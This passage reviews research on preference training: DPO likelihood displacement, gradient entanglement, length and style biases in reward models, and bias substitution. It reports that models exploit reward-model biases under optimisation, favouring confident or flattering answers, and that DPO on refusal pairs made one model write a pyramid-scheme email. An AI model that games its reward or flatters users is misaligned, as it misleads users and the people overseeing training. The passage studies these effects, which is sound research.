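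Displacement can't occur when training on a single one-word pair changes only the output layer. The hidden vector stays fixed, so each step raises the preferred word's logit, lowers the rejected word's and leaves the others unchanged. Im and Li derived their ordering for output-layer training, which helps explain why the ordering predicts delays but not displacement.

### Why similar answers fall together

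Longer answers need a more general account. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, write the effect of one small DPO step in terms of two gradients. Let $g_w$ be the direction in the model's weights that most increases the preferred answer's log-probability, and $g_l$ the same for the rejected answer. Then, for some positive constant $C$,

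$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w)\approx C\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2-g_w\cdot g_l\big),\qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_l)\approx C\big(g_w\cdot g_l-\lVert g_l\rVert^2\big).$$

Each answer's change depends on the other's gradient, which Yuan and colleagues call gradient entanglement. In an invented example, let $g_w=(2,0)$ and compare two rejected answers whose gradients have the same length:

| Rejected answer's gradient | Change in preferred answer | Change in rejected answer | Change in the gap |
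|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1), similar direction | −2 | −4 | +2 |
| (1, 3), different direction | +2 | −8 | +10 |

The gap grows in proportion to $\lVert g_w-g_l\rVert^2$, so the model learns a pair more slowly when the two gradients are similar, much as in Im and Li's account. Similar gradients can also lower the preferred answer's probability.

If $g_w$ is the longer gradient, the probabilities of both answers can rise instead. Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on the same summarisation data, and saw both probabilities rise in Mistral-7B and both fall in Llama-3-8B. A rise in both is a problem when the rejected answer is unsafe.

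Two answers can have similar gradients because they share wording. Suppose the preferred answer is "He was probably born in 1741" and the rejected one is "He was definitely born in 1741". Yuan and colleagues proved, in a simplified model, that the first training step leaves the probability of the words before the difference unchanged, makes "probably" more likely, and makes the shared ending "born in 1741" less likely. The proof assumes that the shared ending is at least as likely after the preferred word as after the rejected one. A longer shared ending lowers the probability of the whole preferred answer more.

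Yuan and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 small, a much smaller model, to label the sentiment of tweets. With one-word answers such as "Positive", the preferred answer became more likely. With "Positive sentiment" it became less likely, and with "Positive sentiment based on my judgement" it fell further. The experiment supports the effect of a shared ending, but the formula did not predict these falls, because the measured gradients did not meet its condition for one. They suggest that the one-step approximation was too loose.

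This fall in probability doesn't necessarily harm the behaviour. If "probably" gains probability and "born in 1741" loses more, this sentence becomes less likely, but the model may still hedge more often using different wording.

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) describes the squeezing effect, which also affects where the probability goes. Lowering the probability of an already unlikely answer mostly raises the probability of whichever answer was most likely before. If three words have probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, one large step against the third gives about 90%, 9% and 1%, so the second word also loses probability even though the step was not aimed at it.

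This matters for datasets such as UltraFeedback, where other models wrote the answers and the model being trained may assign a low probability to both answers in a pair. If its own most likely answer is overconfident, lowering the probability of a different overconfident answer could make its own even more likely.

Squeezing cannot fully explain displacement, though. Razin and colleagues point out that squeezing also occurs when the hidden vector is fixed, even though training on a single one-word pair then causes no displacement. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports both effects together in a small model, Pythia-410M, trained on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness.

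### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% after training on a dataset made up mostly of pairs with nearly alike answers. Razin and colleagues took about 370 unsafe prompts, sampled two answers to each from the model, and marked refusals as better than non-refusals. The model already refused most of the time, so both answers were refusals for over 70% of the prompts, and for these they used a reward model to pick the preferred one.

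One prompt asked for an email recruiting retired women to a pyramid scheme. The preferred answer began "I cannot write an email encouraging women to join a pyramid scheme" and the rejected one began "I can't help you with a pyramid scheme". After DPO, the model wrote the email. Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate fell too, from 80.5% to 54.8%. The training data did not reward helpfulness, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness cannot explain these drops.

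To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues used the similarity score described earlier, $\langle h_+,h_-\rangle-\lVert h_+\rVert^2$, which they call CHES (centred hidden embedding similarity). They first tested it on UltraFeedback by training models on sets of 512 pairs, each set drawn from one of five score levels. Preferred answers gained probability at low scores, but lost more and more of it as the score rose. Edit distance did not predict the losses, so two answers can be nearly alike in a model's embeddings without sharing much wording.

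The score also depends on length. Hidden vectors in current models nearly always have positive dot products, so a long rejected answer tends to raise the score and a long preferred answer tends to lower it. In the composer pair, the preferred answer is the flat answer plus a hedge, so the score is probably negative and DPO is fairly unlikely to suppress the hedged answer. When the question is about the capital of France, the preferred answer is "Paris" and the rejected answer adds the hedge, so the score is probably positive. By this measure, when DPO is used to teach calibrated confidence, it is more likely to suppress a justified plain answer than a justified hedge. Razin and colleagues did not test pairs like these, and they used a length-corrected score for the refusal data.

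One experiment compared three remedies with standard DPO. The first added a term to the loss that rewards the model for imitating the preferred answer. The second replaced the data with human-labelled pairs of a refusal and a compliant answer. The third kept only the 5% of the original pairs whose answers had the lowest similarity scores.

| Training | Gemma-2B-IT: change in preferred log-probability | Llama-3-8B-Instruct: change in preferred log-probability | Refusal rate |
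|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with imitation term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| DPO on the least similar 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with imitation |

In the last row, the preferred refusals became much less likely, but the models refused more often. Most of the remaining pairs contrasted a refusal with a compliant answer, so the probability presumably went to other refusals. A fall in the preferred answer's probability is therefore a warning sign, but it does not prove that the behaviour has got worse. The filter also had to remove most of the data. Keeping 5% left about 18 pairs, and refusals dropped again once the researchers kept more than 15%.

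Later work has confirmed that displacement is common. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) lists eleven papers that report it. In some apparent cases, though, the preferred answer remains more likely than it was under the starting model. In *ACPO* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, the preferred answer's reward under DPO rose at first and then declined to about +2, while the rejected answer's fell to −25. A reward of zero means no change from the starting model, so the preferred answer had lost only some of its gains.

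The case against similar pairs remains tentative. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) summarises Razin and colleagues' results as suggesting that such pairs "might contribute more than others" to displacement. Razin and colleagues left open whether filtering by CHES would help with general instructions. Pang and colleagues tried this filtering on UltraFeedback with Llama-3-8B. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 9.4% with all the pairs to 8.1% with 90% of them and 6.2% with half. In general chat many different answers are acceptable, so the lost probability may usually shift to harmless answers.

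### Pairs that the starting model ranks wrongly

DPO can also fail by changing the model too little. Chen, Malladi and colleagues measured ranking accuracy in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024). This is the share of pairs for which the model gives the preferred answer at least as much probability as the rejected one. Unlike the reward margin, it shows which answer the model now favours. Most of the preference-trained models they tested scored below 60%.

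Researchers trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on HH-RLHF and followed 1,000 of the training pairs. When the validation loss was at its lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the starting model ranked wrongly. It had mostly widened the gap between answers that the model already ranked correctly. They found the same pattern with GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B, though only on this dataset.

Chen and colleagues also proved how far the loss on a pair must fall before its order changes. If the starting model gives the rejected answer $e^c$ times the probability of the preferred one, the model ranks the pair correctly exactly when

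$$\text{loss}\le-\log\sigma(\beta c).$$

For the composer pair with $\beta=0.1$, the threshold is the margin of 0.8 calculated earlier, which corresponds to a loss of 0.371. Small differences between words add up in long answers, and if $c$ reaches 50, the loss has to fall to 0.007. The pairs that were hardest to correct with DPO were much longer than the easy ones. Nearly identical answers may need a smaller shift because most of their words are the same, but their similar gradients also make the shift slower.

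Models under-learn these pairs, even though the preference data does not prevent them from learning them. For Zephyr-7B-DPO, a chat model, Chen and colleagues calculated that perfect optimisation would typically give a ranking accuracy of 99%, but the model's actual accuracy was 42%. Length accounts for some of the shortfall, since longer answers have lower probabilities, but after correcting for length the figures were still 98% and 54%.

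Training for longer would not necessarily close this gap. In a run with Pythia-2.8B, the model's accuracy at ranking the answers in its training data and the win rate of the answers it wrote rose together at first. Later, the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising.

### Imitating the preferred answer instead

Pang and colleagues divided UltraFeedback pairs into three levels of difficulty by score gap, with the smallest gaps counted as hardest. They used DPO to train Llama-3-8B separately on 5,000 pairs from each level. Win rates on AlpacaEval 2 declined steadily from the easy set to the hard one. On the harder sets, the training loss also fell more slowly and the margins stayed smaller. The amount of data cannot explain the difference, because the sets were the same size. This is one of the closest parallels in free text to Im and Li's result, although Pang and colleagues sorted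 pairs by rating and not by behaviour.

They suggest that training on the hard pairs gives poor results because similar answers cause displacement. But the embedding distances mentioned earlier tended to be larger for pairs with small score gaps, which fits this explanation poorly. The answers in those pairs were often quite different but about equally good. The label for such a pair may be close to arbitrary, which would explain the poor results without displacement.

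The MixDPO method keeps the hard pairs but changes the loss for them. It sorts the pairs from large to small score gaps and applies DPO to those with a gap of at least 0.5. For the remaining 7,387 pairs, about 12% of the data, it then drops the rejected answer and uses ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which directly raises the preferred answer's probability.

Pang and colleagues compared MixDPO with standard DPO and with Selective DPO, which discards the hard pairs. They tested the models on AlpacaEval 2, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, a set of demanding user requests.

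| Model and method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B: before | 3.7% | 10.2% | 3.9% | 4.82 |
| Llama-3-8B: DPO | 9.4% | 16.8% | 20.4% | 5.94 |
| Llama-3-8B: Selective DPO | 8.9% | 30.4% | 20.5% | 5.82 |
| Llama-3-8B: MixDPO | 14.4% | 36.7% | 16.6% | 6.17 |
| Mistral-7B: before | 2.4% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 4.53 |
| Mistral-7B: DPO | 5.1% | 4.7% | 10.0% | 5.14 |
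| Mistral-7B: Selective DPO | 3.9% | 5.5% | 10.2% | 4.98 |
| Mistral-7B: MixDPO | 7.7% | 6.7% | 10.2% | 5.55 |

On Arena-Hard, the Llama model did worse with MixDPO than with standard DPO, although the MixDPO paper describes the improvement as consistent. On AlpacaEval 2, MixDPO beat DPO with Qwen-2.5-7B, with the Argilla data, and with a Llama model that had already had instruction training.

In the most informative ablation, three models received the same DPO training on the easy pairs. One then continued with DPO on the hard pairs, one stopped, and one learned to imitate the preferred answers in those pairs. Imitation gave a clearly better length-controlled win rate than stopping and lowered the raw win rate only slightly. So the hard pairs contained something useful, but it may have had nothing to do with the contrast between the answers. Pang and colleagues note that the imitation stage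 counteracts DPO's tendency to produce overly long responses. Shorter answers that win about as often raise the length-controlled rate, even if the model has learned no subtle distinctions.

The other ablations, all with Llama-3-8B, show how fragile the gain is:

| Variant | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|
| MixDPO as designed | 14.4% |
| Imitation for all gaps below 1 | 6.5% |
| Imitation for all gaps below 1.5 | 3.8% |
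| Hardest tenth swapped with the next hardest tenth | 8.7% |
| Hard pairs chosen by embedding distance | 8.8% |
| Imitation of all preferred answers, no DPO | 0.3% |

Swapping two neighbouring tenths of the data removed the whole advantage over standard DPO (9.4%). The variant closest to using nearly alike answers chose the hard pairs by embedding distance. It did not beat DPO either, although that run used a lower learning rate. Imitation without DPO left the model far worse than it began. A further control would be to imitate the rejected answers of the same 7,387 pairs. The two answers in each pair have nearly the same rating, so the result might be similar, which would mean that the preference labels contributed little.

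On TruthfulQA, MixDPO scored two points above DPO with Llama and one point below it with Mistral, so it did not clearly improve truthfulness. On the maths problems in GSM8K, DPO cut Mistral's score from 38.5 to 30.5, while MixDPO kept it at 38.5. Few answers to a maths problem are correct, so almost any displacement does harm.

### When a subtle pair still has something to teach

When both answers in a pair are refusals, the pair can't teach a model whether to refuse, whatever loss function is used. A developer who wants more refusals should drop the pair or replace the rejected answer with a compliant one. When two answers are equally good, there may be no real preference to learn.

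In the composer pair, by contrast, the label is right, and the few words that differ between the answers express exactly the behaviour the developer wants. DPO can fail here because the model starts out strongly favouring the flat answer, or because the effect of the shared wording outweighs the useful part of the update. Training the model to imitate the preferred answer could help, since that answer contains the hedge. Yuan and colleagues propose keeping the comparison but restricting it to the words that matter, which would reduce the effect of the shared wording.

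Imitation is weaker when the right behaviour is to leave something out. Training a model to reproduce "Paris" doesn't show it that adding "I think" would be a mistake. The rejected answer does show this, so the loss has to use both answers. Adding an imitation term to DPO keeps the comparison between them, and in the refusal experiment it protected the preferred answers. But when Pang and colleagues added such a term on UltraFeedback, Llama-3-8B's length-controlled win rate was 4.3%, less than half that of standard DPO.

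## Length and style against accuracy in reward models

So far, the easy behaviour and the subtle one have mostly come from different pairs, but a single pair can contain both. When the preferred answer is longer and more accurate, a reward model can fit the pair by scoring length alone.

In an invented example, a reward model computes $r = a\cdot\text{length} + b\cdot\text{accuracy}$, with $a$ and $b$ starting at zero. In every pair, the preferred answer is 4 units longer and 1 unit more accurate. Each update then moves $(a,b)$ along $(4,1)$, so length supplies 16/17 of the margin. When two behaviours have separate pairs, the pairs for the subtle one keep most of their weight in training until the model learns them. Here the same pairs teach both behaviours, so they lose weight as the model learns length. By the time the margin reaches 3, a pair has little weight left, and accuracy has contributed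 only 0.18 to the margin. If a wrong answer is then 4 units longer and 1 unit less accurate than a right one, the model scores the wrong answer 2.65 higher.

Pairs in which the more accurate answer is shorter can correct this, if there are enough of them. Suppose people always prefer the more accurate answer, and it is the longer one in a share $p$ of the pairs. The first step changes the margin of the other pairs in proportion to

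$$1-16(2p-1),$$

which is negative once $p$ exceeds 53.1%. More training would eventually fix those pairs, because accuracy alone ranks every pair correctly.

### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is a neural network's tendency to rely on easy features. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured it in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, using artificial data in which several features each predict the label perfectly. They define a feature as simpler if the best classifier using only that feature needs fewer straight pieces in its decision boundary. The simple feature needs one piece, while a complex feature along which the classes alternate in five bands needs four.

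Researchers tested which features a trained network used by shuffling a feature's values between examples. In one test, the data had one simple feature and 249 complex ones. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 249 complex ones made no difference. The network could have learned the complex features, because networks trained without the simple one reached 100% accuracy.

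The result was similar for images that stacked a handwritten 0 or 1 with a photo of a car or a truck. Several standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them could classify the photos alone with 95.4% accuracy.

Networks relied on the simple feature alone even when it predicted the label 95% of the time and the complex features predicted it 100% of the time, so their accuracy stayed at about 95%. This is the clearest evidence that a network can overuse a feature because it is easy to learn, since the complex features were more useful.

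The same feature would be the easy one by Im and Li's measure. If the bands are symmetrical, the distance between the two classes' averages along a complex feature is zero, even though the feature predicts the label perfectly. But Shah and colleagues trained their networks from scratch. A pretrained language model may already represent something like factual accuracy in a simple form, so the bias toward simple features could be much weaker in reward models.

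Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, studied competition between groups of examples instead of features. They gave an image classifier an easy group (flowers against aquatic mammals) and a hard one (medium-sized mammals against carnivores), with equal amounts of data. They also trained on each group separately, which is the control missing from Im and Li's experiments on pairs of personas. The amplification factor is

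$$k=\frac{\text{accuracy gap after joint training}}{\text{accuracy gap after separate training}}.$$

For ResNet-18, a widely used image network, $k$ was 1.19 ± 0.12 across 30 such tasks, so joint training widened the gap by about a fifth. In the flowers example, the network eventually fitted both groups' training images perfectly, but its test accuracy on the hard group stayed lower. The factor $k$ peaked early in training and then settled just above 1, so stopping early made the disparity worse. Wider versions of the network barely amplified the gap, and LeNet, a much simpler network, narrowed it ($k=0.84$).

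Bell and Sagun found the same effect in some comparisons between groups of people. In a network that estimated ages from photos, joint training on balanced data widened most of the accuracy gaps between faces annotators had labelled as black and faces in other groups. These results suggest that equal numbers of refusal and confidence pairs would not guarantee that a model learns both behaviours equally well. However, the amplification is modest and depends on the model, and nobody appears to have measured $k$ for preference training.

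### Length in early reward models

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained Llama-7B reward models on three datasets. WebGPT contains long answers to questions with human preferences, Stack contains technical answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD contains conversations in which a model was prompted to write the worse reply.

They trained for five epochs and defined the model's confidence on each training pair as the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's, averaged over epochs two to five. For most pairs it stayed close to zero, so the models had learned little from them. The preferred answer was usually the longer one in pairs that the models ranked correctly by a large margin, and the shorter one in pairs that they ranked wrongly by a large margin. The models were therefore most certain when they favoured the longer answer, whether or not it was the preferred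 one.

Because this analysis leaves out the first epoch, it shows which feature the models relied on, but not whether they learned it first.

Singhal and colleagues then tried to remove the bias. One method balanced the data by discarding pairs until, for any given difference in length, the preferred answer was shorter as often as it was longer. Another added pairs in which the rejected answer came from a different prompt, so that relevance decided the comparison. In the table, "correlation" means the correlation between reward and length across eight answers to the same prompt.

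| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs where the longer answer is preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Standard training: accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Standard training: correlation | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Balanced data: accuracy | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Balanced data: correlation | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| Added mismatched pairs: accuracy | 62.5% | 72.6% | 80% |
| Added mismatched pairs: correlation | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.43 |

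All three datasets favoured longer answers only mildly, yet the rewards followed length closely. In each dataset, the share of preferences for the longer answer exceeds the 53.1% threshold from the invented example, though that threshold depends on how much easier length is to distinguish than accuracy.

Balancing removed the correlation on WebGPT and Stack, but hardly changed it on RLCD. On WebGPT, it also lowered the reward model's accuracy to little better than chance, which suggests that the model had learned little besides length. Part of that drop may come from having fewer pairs. Adding mismatched pairs worked better overall, reducing the correlation without lowering accuracy.

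The bias carried over into the language models trained with these rewards. On WebGPT, reinforcement learning increased the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens. When Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. Simulated judges preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Training with the learned reward models gave 58%, 58% and 63%. The judges may favour long answers, but that does not fully explain these results. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model produced longer text than training on the formula did, but the judges preferred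 it only 48% of the time.

DPO also lengthened answers on all three datasets, so the problem can occur without a separate reward model. But a reward model trained for harmlessness scored longer answers slightly lower, probably because a short refusal is usually harmless. Length is easy to detect, but the data determine whether a model learns to reward or penalise it.

### Real preference or overuse

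A reward model may favour long answers because people prefer them, in which case it has learned something true about its data. Or it may give length more weight than people do because length is easy to use.

The first explanation has some support. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), response length had the strongest association with people's ratings of AI answers, even after controlling for the prompt, the answer's position and the model that wrote it. But long answers often contain more information, so this association cannot show whether people were rewarding length or content.

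*Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes research that traces reliance on irrelevant features to two sources: preferred answers have more of the feature on average, and the feature is correlated with qualities that do matter. Balancing the lengths of answers in the data removes only the first source. On RLCD, the reward model may have continued to favour long answers because they were more helpful.

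A better test changes the feature while keeping the content fixed, then compares people's choices with the models' scores. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite answers to increase one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the scores of four reward models.

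The reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority's in 39.4% of cases on average, and in more than half of cases for vagueness and jargon. The average correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was +0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for people, so on average the model favoured features that people slightly disliked. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' choices than of people's, but this comparison leaves out the opposite signs.

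The models' preference for lists, by contrast, mostly reflects a real human preference. The models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, and people disagreed with them in only about 15% of cases. In a sample of the models' training data, when only one of two answers had a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. In the same sample, people had chosen the answer with more jargon only 54.4% of the time. The models turned this slight lean into a much stronger preference for jargon than the people judging the rewritten pairs had.

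This experiment can show that a reward model overuses a feature, but not that it does so because the feature is easy to learn, since the researchers did not measure how easy each feature was to learn. A direct test would follow Shah and colleagues and train reward models on data in which the researchers control how reliable each feature is and how easy it is to detect. The rewritten answers are also artificial, and people who dislike padding may still prefer an ordinary long answer because it covers more.

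Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to correct the models by adding pairs in which the rejected answer had been rewritten to contain more of the unwanted feature. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose for lists, where the models had already matched people, and for flattery, which the models had favoured less than people did.

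### Subtle errors in a plain style

Other benchmarks test whether a reward model can recognise a correct answer when style favours a wrong one. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) starts with pairs of a good and a bad answer that often differ only slightly. In one pair explaining Schrödinger's cat, the wrong answer says "entanglement" where the right one says "superposition". A reward model scored the right answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. Adding a few words to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66.

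GPT-4o wrote most of the answers, and each one comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every style of right answer with every style of wrong answer gives nine comparisons. In the easy ones the right answer has the more elaborate style, in the normal ones the styles match, and in the hard ones the wrong answer is more elaborate. These are results for three of the nearly 40 models tested in 2024:

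| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

The Skywork model had the highest overall average but did worse than chance on the hard comparisons, with an accuracy of 28.4% in maths and 30.7% in code. SOLAR had the opposite bias and did best when the right answer was plainer.

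Results also differed by subject. Averaged over all nine comparisons, the Skywork model scored 95.7% on safety, where the main question is whether to refuse, but only 69.5% on factual errors in chat, 60.6% on maths and 54.5% on code. This resembles the mixture of refusals and calibrated confidence in the opening example. But because the model had finished training, the results show only where it was weaker, not the order in which it learned.

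Because the same facts appear in every style, the drop in accuracy from normal to hard measures how far style overrides correctness. It does not show whether the model relies on style more than people do, because the labels record which answer is correct, not which one people would choose.

The gap had narrowed by September 2026, especially for general-purpose models. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that accuracy was lower on hard pairs than on normal ones by 1.7 percentage points for GPT-6, 8.8 points for the paper's own judge, and 16.8 points for a recent Skywork reward model. The leading Skywork model in 2024 had a gap of 28.1 points. Laya, another group of judges, still scored only 34–41% on hard pairs. Style therefore remains a problem mainly for the smaller, specialised models that developers often use to supply rewards.

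*BiasReducer* (2026) adds a test made of 1,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. In each pair, the answer people preferred is the shorter or less formatted one. If length is a useful clue to what people like, even a model that gives it exactly the right weight will do badly on pairs selected because people chose against it, so a low score doesn't necessarily show that a model overweights length.

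*UNMASK* (2026) found that length and formatting gave clues to the right answers in RewardBench 2, a common test of reward models. In the benchmark's factuality questions, for example, Markdown headings helped to predict the right answer, so a model could gain part of its score without checking any facts.

Even strong models can struggle to spot small errors. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) asked models to judge mathematical proofs written in a formal language. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025, was right 70% of the time on proofs with deliberate mistakes, 60% on long but incorrect proofs and 52% on proofs that differed only slightly from correct ones.

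### Biases that remain after correction

Developers have responded to length bias by curating their training data, and some newer reward models now have the opposite bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them recent, on primary-school maths problems. Each problem had a wrong answer and a correct one, both averaging under 200 words, and a padded version of the correct answer averaging 477 words. A model without length bias should choose the correct answer over the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded. The older model chose the correct answer more often when it was padded, while several newer ones chose it less often, so padding could make them prefer a wrong answer.

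This reversal is hard to explain by ease of detection alone, because length is as easy to detect as before. That ease may explain why reward models respond so strongly to length, but the training data determine whether they favour longer or shorter responses.

The same paper has the most direct evidence about calibrated confidence. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before some answers. All five models preferred a wrong answer stated plainly to the same wrong answer with the hedge. When the correct answer had the hedge, the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%. A language model trained on such rewards would learn to avoid hedging even when it was likely to be wrong.

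They could reduce this bias without retraining. They averaged the reward model's final hidden vectors for hedged answers and for plain ones, took the difference, and scaled it to length 1 to get a direction $p$. They then removed that direction from each new hidden vector $h$:

$$h' = h-(p\cdot h)\,p.$$

The difference between averages is a vector of the kind whose length Im and Li use to measure distinguishability. After the correction, the models still preferred plain answers when they could identify the correct answer and hedged ones when they could not. Similar corrections reduced length bias and a bias towards answers in certain positions. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 changed by less than one percentage point.

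The method did not work for flattery. On questions the reward models could answer correctly, they still favoured a user's wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time. Removing the corresponding direction also made them less likely to agree with users who were right. A feature mixed with useful information is harder to remove than one, such as length, that lies mostly along a single direction.

### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

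Removing a bias may lead a model to exploit a different one. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a recent Skywork reward model. They subtracted a penalty for length from each score:

$$\text{reward}=\text{reward model's score}-\lambda\,\frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}.$$

They ran the training four times for each of three penalty strengths. The table compares no penalty with the strongest one:

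| | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused both changes. The penalty therefore made calibrated confidence worse, rather than just slowing its improvement.

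The composer example suggests how this could happen. If "I think, but I'm not certain" takes about eight tokens, a penalty with $\lambda=8$ deducts 0.64 for the hedge, on top of whatever the reward model already deducts for uncertainty.

Lamparth and colleagues interpret the results as optimisation shifting from length to confidence. That fits the rise in confidence, but a simpler explanation for the larger fall in accuracy could be that short answers leave out reasoning the model needs to reach the right fact. Asking the starting model for equally short answers would help distinguish the two explanations. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so the model had probably not lost the knowledge itself.

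Flattery did not change significantly in this experiment, but it might in others. Across 14,375 answers from eight language models to people describing personal conflicts, those that sided with a user whom other people had blamed were about 125 characters shorter. A length penalty could therefore also favour flattery.

A test on a fixed set of answers can miss such shifts, because training changes which answers the model writes. Lamparth and colleagues prove this with four hypothetical starting models. All four cases use the same reward model, correction and test data, so every benchmark score is the same. Yet training against the corrected reward succeeds cleanly in one case, succeeds but strengthens another bias in the second, replaces one bias with another in the third, and overcorrects in the fourth.

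They also retested a published correction that removes the overall relationship between reward and length. On one set of prompts, it reduced the average size of the correlation from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled all the answers. But reinforcement learning compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts all four recent reward models now favoured shorter answers. For three of them, the within-prompt correlation was stronger than before the correction.

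To detect substitution, developers have to train a model on the corrected reward, or at least use that reward to choose among a model's answers, and then measure other biases as well as accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting bias, and none reported all of these steps or measured confidence in the answers that the corrected reward produced.

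## Helpfulness, harmlessness, verbosity and coherence trained in sequence

A length penalty can damage calibrated confidence even though it targets only length. Preference pairs can have similar side effects, because training on one behaviour may strengthen or weaken another. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues measured these effects by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two behaviours, one after the other, and testing both after each stage. They did this in both orders on four datasets:

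- Anthropic's HH-RLHF has separate sets of pairs for helpfulness and harmlessness.
- HelpSteer2 has ratings from 0 to 4 for several qualities of a response. The researchers used verbosity (the amount of detail) and coherence (how well organised and easy to follow a response is). They paired responses to the same prompt whose ratings differed by at least one point.
- PKU-SafeRLHF has labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Many of its harmlessness pairs set a refusal against a clearly unsafe answer.
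- UltraFeedback provided pairs for instruction-following and honesty.

*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that HH-RLHF contains nearly 170,000 pairs and PKU-SafeRLHF contains 83,400. Bhandari and colleagues used at most 9,000 pairs per behaviour, and only about 2,000 for each of the two behaviours from HelpSteer2. In each stage, they trained for one pass through the data with $\beta=0.3$ and updated only a LoRA adapter, a set of added weights about 1% as large as the model.

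Second-stage training used the first-stage model as its reference, but all reported margins are relative to the original model. Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs with a margin above zero, so 50% again means no change.

### Strong and weak signals

| Behaviour | Margin after training on it alone | Accuracy after training on it alone | Final accuracy as first stage | Final accuracy as second stage |
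|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: harmlessness | 0.93 | 67.0% | 61.4% | 59.7% |
| HH-RLHF: helpfulness | 0.73 | 66.1% | 55.4% | 57.8% |
| HelpSteer2: verbosity | 4.05 | 86.1% | 80.1% | 83.9% |
| HelpSteer2: coherence | 0.93 | 66.0% | 57.0% | 59.8% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: harmlessness | 14.07 | 95.6% | 95.9% | 95.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: helpfulness | 0.62 | 67.3% | 57.4% | 58.7% |
| UltraFeedback: instruction-following | 8.20 | 85.1% | 87.8% | 87.9% |
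| UltraFeedback: honesty | 5.33 | 82.4% | 84.1% | 86.0% |

The model learned verbosity much better than coherence, which is consistent with how easily reward models pick up length. The margins probably exaggerate the difference, because they grow more easily on long responses. Accuracy is a safer comparison, at 86.1% for verbosity and 66.0% for coherence.

Harmlessness reached 95.6% in PKU-SafeRLHF but 67.0% in HH-RLHF, with the same model and training settings. So the strength of the signal depends on the preference pairs as well as on the behaviour they teach. A refusal is easy to tell from a clearly unsafe answer, which may explain the higher figure in PKU-SafeRLHF. But Bhandari and colleagues did not measure the distance between hidden representations, and the two datasets also differ in their prompts and labels.

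They observed these differences in signal strength but did not manipulate them. A controlled test could replace the clearly unsafe answers in PKU-SafeRLHF with borderline ones and keep everything else the same.

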